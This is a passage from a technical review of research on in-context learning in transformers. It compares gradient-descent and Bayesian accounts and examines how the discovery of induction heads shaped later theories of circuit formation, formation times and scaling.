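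Von Oswald and colleagues also found a second link to induction circuits in their experiments. Their construction needs x and y in one vector, but in ordinary prompts they are separate tokens. When they trained two layers on separate tokens, the first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token shortly before the loss dropped. The network then performed as well as one gradient step, not two. They infer that the first layer joins each input to its output and the second does the regression, dividing the work as in an induction circuit. Training worked only with softmax in the first layer. They call copying through attention "the second crucial mechanism" for in-context learning and describe these findings as preliminary.

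### How many tasks, examples and training sequences

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculate how much data such a layer needs. They remove parameters that symmetry should make useless, which leaves one matrix Γ with d × (d + 1) entries. Γ acts on the same sum of yᵢxᵢ that the gradient step uses, together with the average of yᵢ². They solve directly for the Γ that minimises squared error plus an L2 penalty, so their theory doesn't follow training step by step.

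Each of the n training sequences contains ℓ examples and uses one of k fixed weight vectors. For large d, the error depends on how each quantity scales with d. The context length ℓ and the number of tasks k must grow in proportion to d, and n in proportion to d². This makes sense for n because Γ has about d² entries to determine. Going from 20 to 40 dimensions therefore takes twice as many examples per sequence and twice as many tasks, but four times as many training sequences.

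- More tasks move the layer from memorising to learning from the context, as in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues.
- More training sequences first lower the error on new tasks, then raise it, then lower it again, a pattern called double descent. Lu and colleagues attribute this to training the model until it fits its data exactly.
- A longer context doesn't always help. The error can go up as well as down as ℓ grows.

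A rough calculation without noise shows why k, the number of training tasks, should be compared with d. If k is smaller than d, the training weight vectors span only k of the d directions, and the layer can't learn from them how to use the rest. With 20 dimensions and 10 tasks, a new random weight vector has on average half of its squared length in directions missing from training. Lu and colleagues' theory doesn't include training time, so its threshold can't come from the race between learning speeds that Nguyen and Reddy found. Experiments with full softmax transformers showed the same scaling with d, which suggests that simplifying to linear attention doesn't matter for this question.

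### Different algorithms, the same answers

A model's predictions are limited evidence of which algorithm it uses, because many algorithms agree once there are enough examples. Gradient descent run for long enough reaches the least-squares answer, and so does ridge regression as its penalty shrinks to zero. The algorithms' predictions differ only when there are too few examples. Given the single example x = (1, 1), y = 2 and the query (1, 0), copying the nearest example's y gives 2, and least squares with the smallest possible weights gives 1. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.4 gives 0.8, and ridge regression with λ = 1 gives 0.67.

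Akyürek and colleagues used linear regression problems with eight dimensions. On data without noise, the predictions of a 16-layer transformer matched least squares closely, and matched one gradient step or ridge regression clearly less closely. The best-matching algorithm changed with the model's depth and the noise in the data, and large models approached the Bayesian answer. The researchers could also decode the weight vector w from the activations of late layers, but this doesn't show how the network computed it, because different methods can produce the same w.

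Theorists have since partly answered the objection that constructions don't show what training finds. According to Lu and colleagues, *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023), by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, shows that linear attention models trained on unlimited data come close to the best possible predictions but break down when the distribution of inputs changes. Lu and colleagues also cite a proof by Zhang, Wu and Bartlett that, for a linear transformer, any solution with minimal loss approximates one gradient step from a learned starting point. For full transformers, however, Lu and colleagues saw no clear consensus in February 2025 on which algorithm performs the regression.

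### From number pairs to text

Regression problems also differ greatly from language. Garg and colleagues trained their models only on regression prompts, whereas a language model acquires in-context learning from ordinary text. von Oswald and colleagues argue that MLPs can first turn inputs into richer representations, on which attention then fits a linear model. A network with one MLP and one attention layer learned sine waves from ten points this way. But they expect their results on linear attention to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

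The gradient-descent account does not fully explain few-shot prompts about facts. One gradient step from zero weights outputs a weighted sum of the answers in the prompt, so for "France Paris, Japan Tokyo, Peru" it can only mix Paris and Tokyo, not produce "Lima". The sum might still help if the vectors for Paris and Tokyo share a component that represents capital cities, which later layers could combine with "Peru", much as with a function vector, but this is a conjecture. The Bayesian account explains this prompt directly, because the examples only have to select a relation the model already knows. It explains tasks outside the training distribution less well, as the test on unseen concepts showed.

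Tests on pretrained language models have not settled whether in-context learning works by gradient descent. The title of a 2023 paper by Dai and colleagues says that language models "implicitly perform gradient descent as meta-optimizers". Another paper is titled *Do Pretrained Transformers Really Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) cites both. The comparison is harder than in regression, where researchers know the loss and can calculate the gradient step. In a language model they must first decide which internal quantities count as the weights of the inner model and which loss it is supposed to minimise. If they choose wrongly, they may find a mismatch even if the model does perform gradient descent. They may also find a match only because in-context learning and gradient descent both make the right answer more likely.

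Recent work on small models has moved towards combining the accounts. Wurgaft and colleagues used ideal Bayesian predictors to forecast which strategy a transformer adopts. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (April 2026) examines which circuit produces each strategy in networks trained on Markov chains. The researchers replaced what each internal connection carried with an average, one connection at a time, and measured how much the predictions changed. An induction head implemented the Bayesian predictor that works on new chains. For memorised chains, a different circuit pooled over many positions to build an internal code for the whole sequence, which later layers used to retrieve the right transition probabilities.

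The two descriptions are therefore compatible in this network, since one gives the ideal prediction and the other the parts that compute it. But a simplified version of the pooling circuit could, with suitable dimensions, also make the ideal predictions on new chains, so the same Bayesian behaviour can come from two mechanisms, only one of which contains an induction head. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, July 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, still treats in-context learning as an algorithm and as Bayesian prediction in separate parts of its chapter on transformers. No experiment has yet traced either kind of computation through a large language model in the way these small networks allow.

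## How far the observation of induction heads guided the theory

In their 2022 paper, Olsson and colleagues hoped that the phase change might be a "Rosetta stone" connecting mechanistic interpretability, learning dynamics and scaling laws. Mechanistic interpretability reverse-engineers the computations inside a network, and learning dynamics studies how training changes a network. Scaling laws are smooth formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. The phase change seemed a good starting point because it appears in small models, takes up a small part of training and concerns in-context learning, an ability that many researchers care about.

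Olsson and colleagues also drew a comparison with physics. Thermodynamics relates the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas without following any particle, and statistical physics later derived its laws from the behaviour of particles. Olsson and colleagues compared scaling laws to thermodynamics and circuits to particles. They knew of no earlier case in which circuits explained a feature of a model's overall loss, so they called the phase change the first bridge between the two levels. The comparison is generous, since they explained one bump in the loss, while statistical physics explained the laws of thermodynamics themselves. Their one proposal about scaling laws was that one-layer transformers might follow different laws from deeper ones because they have no induction heads. Theories of how induction heads form cover attention patterns and training time but do not address that proposal.

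The link to learning dynamics is easier to trace. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues pointed to exact solutions that Andrew Saxe and co-workers had found for linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row. Such a network learns along independent paths, one for each main direction of variation in the data, and Olsson and colleagues suggested that these paths might be thought of as circuits. Two years later, Singh and colleagues published their clamping experiments with Saxe as a co-author. Their toy problem, in which three quantities must multiply to a target, is closely related to his linear networks.

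### Four kinds of guidance

The observation of induction heads guided theories of in-context learning much better in some ways than in others.

- It can set the question that the theorists try to answer.
- It can supply the variables and the simplified model in which they try to answer it.
- It can supply facts that the theory has to reproduce.
- The theory can return predictions about language models, which researchers then confirm.

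A Rosetta stone would need results to travel from theory back to language models too. If they travel only from language models to theory, the theory may be a good account of small networks, but we would learn nothing new from it about large ones.

### What the theorists set out to explain

The table gives the date of each paper's first public version, because conference versions often come later. Reddy's paper, for example, appeared at a conference in 2024, but *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) cites a preprint of it from December 2023. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) dates the work of Akyürek and colleagues to November 2022. Anthropic published its paper on the phase change in March 2022.

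| Work | First version | Starting point | Place of induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | November 2021 | Why few-shot prompts work | None |
| Chan and colleagues | May 2022 | Which statistics of text favour in-context learning | Not part of the account |
| Garg and colleagues | August 2022 | Which functions a transformer can learn from examples | Not part of the account |
| Akyürek and colleagues | November 2022 | Which learning algorithm a transformer runs | Not part of the account |
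| von Oswald and colleagues | December 2022 | Whether in-context learning is gradient descent | A possible special case |
| Bietti and colleagues | June 2023 | How models balance stored knowledge and context | The mechanism that training produced |
| Reddy | December 2023 | Effects of the data, and abrupt learning | The mechanism behind the jump |
| Edelman and colleagues | February 2024 | A simple setting for in-context learning in general | Extended to estimate probabilities |
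| Nichani and colleagues | February 2024 | How transformers learn causal structure | A special case of the main theorem |
| Singh and colleagues | April 2024 | Why induction heads appear suddenly | The subject |
| Muşat and colleagues | 2025 | How induction heads emerge in training | The subject |
| Lavie and colleagues | June 2026 | Why copying appears abruptly | The first layer is the subject |

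Xie and colleagues published before Anthropic, so they can't have been responding to the phase change. Chan and colleagues published two months after Anthropic, but they asked which properties of text produce in-context learning and did not look for a mechanism, so their experiments make sense without the phase change. The three regression papers also came out after March 2022, but they took their problems from statistics, where researchers can compare a transformer with least squares or gradient descent. Researchers were therefore already studying in-context learning through questions that did not come from the work on induction heads.

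The later papers depend on the observation to different degrees. Bietti and colleagues ask how a language model combines facts from its weights with information from its context, and they found the induction head when they looked inside the trained network. Nichani and colleagues ask how attention learns which position depends on which, and they obtain the induction head when each position depends on the one before. Both groups could have asked these questions even if nobody had noticed the bump in the training loss.

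Edelman and colleagues drew on both lines of work. They took the Bayesian view of in-context learning from Xie and colleagues, but objected that regression tasks represent only few-shot learning, which they called a special case of using patterns in the context. Olsson and colleagues gave a similar reason for measuring the fall in loss along a text instead of few-shot accuracy.

Only the last three works in the table take the sudden appearance of the heads as their main question. Muşat and colleagues state the 2022 finding as a numbered hypothesis, that low loss on their task coincides with the appearance of an induction head, and then test it. The observation thus gave a growing share of the theory its main question, but mostly from 2024 onwards and mostly in theories of training. Theories of what a trained model computes hardly depended on it. The two lines of work now appear together in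 the literature. *Selective Induction Heads*, which studies how transformers choose between causal structures in context, cites the regression papers alongside those on induction heads.

### The two-layer circuit as a working model

The observation of induction heads most strongly influenced the choice of model. Singh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers without MLPs and cited Olsson and colleagues as the precedent. Edelman and colleagues went further by deriving their simplified model from a two-layer solution they had written by hand, so the induction circuit determined the theory's variables before any training began.

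The induction circuit helped the mathematics by giving theorists the smallest case in which one layer's learning depends on what another has already learned. Bietti and colleagues point out that earlier analyses of how attention models train had concentrated on a single layer. Such analyses can't show this dependence, which is the behaviour theorists have since worked out in most detail.

The reverse-engineering of 2021 guided the theory's choice of variables more than the training curves of 2022 did. Elhage and colleagues had already separated the previous-token head from the matching and copying steps, so a theorist who knew only their paper could have chosen the same variables. The phase change gave theorists a reason to ask how the parts come together during training.

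The theories also agree on their variables. Muşat and colleagues note that the three numbers that grow in their network correspond one to one with the three parameters of Reddy's earlier model. This agreement is weaker than independent confirmation, because both networks had to label an item by finding the same item earlier in the sequence, and a small two-layer attention network has essentially one way to do that. The agreement shows that the theorists described the same solution consistently, but not that these three quantities produce the bump in a language model.

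Theorists corrected one idea that came with the observation. Singh and colleagues summarise the common explanation of the sudden drop in loss: the previous-token head and the induction head are presumably useless without each other. In the analysis by Muşat and colleagues, this is not quite true, because untrained attention already passes on some of the right label, so copying helps slightly before either layer has learned where to attend. Work on small networks therefore improved the explanation, even where researchers didn't test it on language models.

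### Which of the 2022 facts the theories reproduce

Olsson and colleagues reported several regularities that a theory could try to match. They found that the change was abrupt, did not occur in one-layer models, and fell in the same window of training across model sizes. They also found that the token-loss difference was constant at about 0.4 nats, and that small and large models switched order in how fast they learned.

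The theories reproduce the abruptness and the need for two layers, but this is a weak test because almost any mechanism made of two parts in different layers would have both properties. None of the theories in the table derives the 0.4 nats, the reversal or the position of the window. Aoyama and colleagues explain the shared window best, but they use a formula fitted to measurements, not a theory of training.

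It is hard to derive the missing numbers from a theory of one circuit. The 0.4 nats depend on how often copying helps in ordinary text and on what else the model can already predict, and the theorists removed both from their tasks. Most of the facts they tried to explain came from small experiments instead. Lavie and colleagues, for example, compare the stages in their theory with those that Edelman and colleagues saw in small transformers. The agreement is good, but the comparison doesn't test the theory on a language model.

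### Predictions returned to language models

Researchers have taken a few predictions from the theory back to language models, with mixed results. Singh and colleagues suggested that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues could have tested this, since they used one vocabulary size for real text and a smaller one for artificial languages. Instead, they cited the suggestion as a reason not to compare onset times between the two, and it remains untested in language models.

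Reddy's small network provides a better case. Changes inside it come before the jump in accuracy, which Aoyama and colleagues cite as agreeing with the short delay they saw in language models between attention to the right token and correct predictions. Part of that delay comes from the measure. Accuracy counts only the model's top choice, so moving the right token from 50,257th place to second doesn't change it. When they tracked the token's average rank instead, it improved at about the same time as the attention.

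Lavie and colleagues predict that copying should appear less sharply in transformers with linear attention than in those with softmax. Researchers could check this by training two language models that differ only in this respect and saving frequent checkpoints. They could also test the order of learning. Bietti and colleagues and Muşat and colleagues both find that the output step is learned first and previous-token attention last. Measuring when previous-token attention develops is practical, since Olsson and colleagues scored every head in every snapshot for it. A different order in a language model would not be conclusive, because attending to the previous token is also useful for other purposes and the model may learn it early for those reasons.

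### Formation times in theory and in measurement

Theory and measurement can be compared most directly on the effect of context length, and that is also where they agree least. Muşat and colleagues proved that the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the number of item–label pairs. Aoyama and colleagues found that language models with longer contexts need fewer updates to form one. The table compares these results with those of the Markov-chain theory in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* for a context that grows from 256 to 2,048 tokens.

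| Account | Rule for the number of updates | Updates at 2,048 relative to 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Muşat and colleagues, theory | N² | 64 times |
| Markov chains, loss on the last prediction | N / log N | About 5.8 times |
| Markov chains, loss at every position | N / (log N)² | About 4.2 times |
| Aoyama and colleagues, same batch size | C^(−0.62) | About 0.28 times |
| Aoyama and colleagues, same tokens per update | C^(−0.25) | About 0.59 times |

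The last row follows from their formula, in which the number of updates is proportional to B^(−0.37) × C^(−0.62), where B is the batch size and C the context length. If the batch shrinks as the context grows, so that each update covers the same number of tokens, the number of updates is proportional to C^(−0.25). Longer contexts then still reduce the number of updates, but by much less. The 0.59 is an extrapolation, because an eightfold exchange of batch size for context length lies outside the combinations they trained.

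These rows describe different quantities, so they don't contradict one another. In the task of Muşat and colleagues, a longer context adds only wrong answers, but in ordinary text it also adds right ones. Multiplying Aoyama and colleagues' repetition rates gives the share of tokens that start a repeated pair, roughly 1% in passages of 64 tokens and 6% in passages of 1,024. On average, the shorter passages therefore contain less than one such token each, and the longer ones contain about 66.

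Muşat and colleagues also leave out sampling noise. They compute each update from the whole data distribution, so their theory has no batch size, which is one of the two variables in the measured formula. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that the onset depends on how many tokens the model sees per update, and a longer context raises that number unless the batch shrinks. The two studies also time different events, the last of three weights passing one half in the theory and the prefix-matching score starting to rise in the fit.

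The evidence that extra repetition explains why long contexts help is weak. Aoyama and colleagues kept batch size and context length fixed and varied the share of passages with repeated pairs. Induction heads tended to start forming earlier with more repetition (a rank correlation of −0.64), but with so few models the trend could be chance (p = 0.12).

One experiment could connect the two results. Researchers would train a small transformer on passages of 256 to 2,048 tokens, each with one scored question, one earlier pair that answers it, and otherwise only text that never repeats. They would keep the number of scored questions per update fixed, repeat the runs with several batch sizes, and use the prefix-matching score to date the onset of induction heads, as in the language models. If the theory carries over, the number of updates before onset should rise steeply with length, at least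 for large batches. The researchers would then restore the features of normal training one at a time: scoring every position, letting repeats accumulate with length, and using the usual optimiser. If restoring a feature reversed the trend, that feature would be what the theory lacks.

Muşat and colleagues suggest that the "effective" context may be much shorter than the actual one, because words in real text come in bursts and the useful earlier occurrence is often nearby. They leave this as a hypothesis. If it is right, the N² law might hold when N is the effective context length rather than the actual one. The experiment could also test this by moving the answering pair closer to the question without changing the length of the passage.

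The three kinds of research that Olsson and colleagues hoped to link now all have results about induction heads. Interpretability researchers have described the circuit, research on learning dynamics has results on formation times, and Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula with a method from the 2020 work by Kaplan and colleagues on scaling laws. But theorists still can't derive that formula, or even the sign of its context exponent, from the circuit and the formation times.

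### How later measurement changed the question

New measurements also changed what the theories had to explain. In 2022, the bump seemed to mark when models learned to use their context in general. The HAPAX experiments by Şahin and colleagues tied the bump to copying and showed that models can learn few-shot tasks without going through the bump.

Those experiments also suggest why the bump is visible. Nearly a third of the tokens in the training text completed a pair that had already appeared in the context. (This count is looser than the 6% above because any earlier occurrence qualifies, and the text and context length also differ.) A skill that helps on even some of these tokens can noticeably lower the average loss, whereas few-shot tasks make up very little of ordinary text.

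This narrows the scope of the theories of circuit formation but doesn't make them less accurate. They explain how a network learns to find an earlier match and copy what followed, and that now looks like the right explanation for the bump. They no longer explain, if they ever did, how a model comes to answer "Lima" after two other countries and their capitals. Theories of regression and Bayesian inference never relied on the bump, so they are unaffected.

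The introductions of the theoretical papers were slow to reflect the change. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues had described their evidence for large models as correlational. By 2025 Muşat and colleagues wrote that this work "traces back the majority of transformers' ICL capabilities" to induction heads (ICL is in-context learning). In June 2026 Lavie and colleagues said it gave extensive evidence of a "causal role in ICL in LLMs across scales", although its ablations covered only models of up to six layers. Aoyama and colleagues were more careful and noted that Yin and Steinhardt had found a different set of heads behind few-shot learning. The theorems hold however much induction heads contribute to a large model, but the reason for proving them depends partly on that contribution.

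### Gains and costs of a small target

The observation was useful first because it was precise. Olsson and colleagues described a circuit of two heads, a score for detecting it and the period of training in which to look for it. This was specific enough for outside researchers to replicate within the same publication and for later groups to prove partly wrong. It also encouraged new methods. Singh and colleagues borrowed the idea of clamping from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists switch neurons on and off in living animals. They argued that studying saved checkpoints gives only correlational evidence about learning, so researchers must intervene while the network learns. Şahin and colleagues gave a similar reason for changing the loss. Both experiments needed a well-defined event to delay, hasten or remove.

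Olsson and colleagues had made a broader version of this argument in 2022. They thought large models were too complicated to take apart weight by weight, so they proposed studying them more as neuroscientists study the brain, by watching it develop, examining injuries and disturbing its activity. They argued that if a network consists of circuits, it should be possible to describe its training as the development of those circuits. This approach has since gained recognition. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list "developmental interpretability", the study of how models learn, as one of six orientations in the field. They use induction heads as a case study three times, when discussing feature extraction, circuits and learning dynamics.

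Barez and colleagues also describe recent calls for interpretability research to make claims that others can reproduce and could in principle refute. Induction heads do well by this standard. Other groups have found them in many models, and the strong claim about in-context learning was clear enough to test, with the HAPAX experiments giving evidence against it. The benefit for safety is less clear. Lavie and colleagues developed their theory partly out of concern that an ability that appears without warning could move a model into a higher risk class before anyone has prepared for it. No one has yet used a theory of induction heads to forecast the appearance of any other ability in a language model.

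One criticism is that the observation directed effort towards what was easy to isolate. Theorists removed MLPs because copying doesn't need them, and chose tasks that only an induction circuit could solve, so they could hardly have discovered that some other mechanism mattered more. Olsson and colleagues had warned that other combinations of heads might form during the same period of training, but the theoretical papers that followed examined the one combination that was already understood.

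Tom Lieberum questioned a different part of the programme in a comment published with the 2022 paper. He reported that small models learned induction on an artificial dataset with contexts of only four tokens, and concluded that the minimum length depends on the data and not on the model. He also wondered whether studying the statistics of language in this way would be of much use to interpretability. His conclusion fits the later finding that models need longer contexts to learn induction from web text. His doubt has held up less well, because the work on repetition in training text transferred to language models more readily than the rest of the research.

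It is harder to judge how much the narrow focus held back the theory, since nobody knows what theorists would have studied instead. None of the seven accounts in the table above of how circuits form includes function vector heads.
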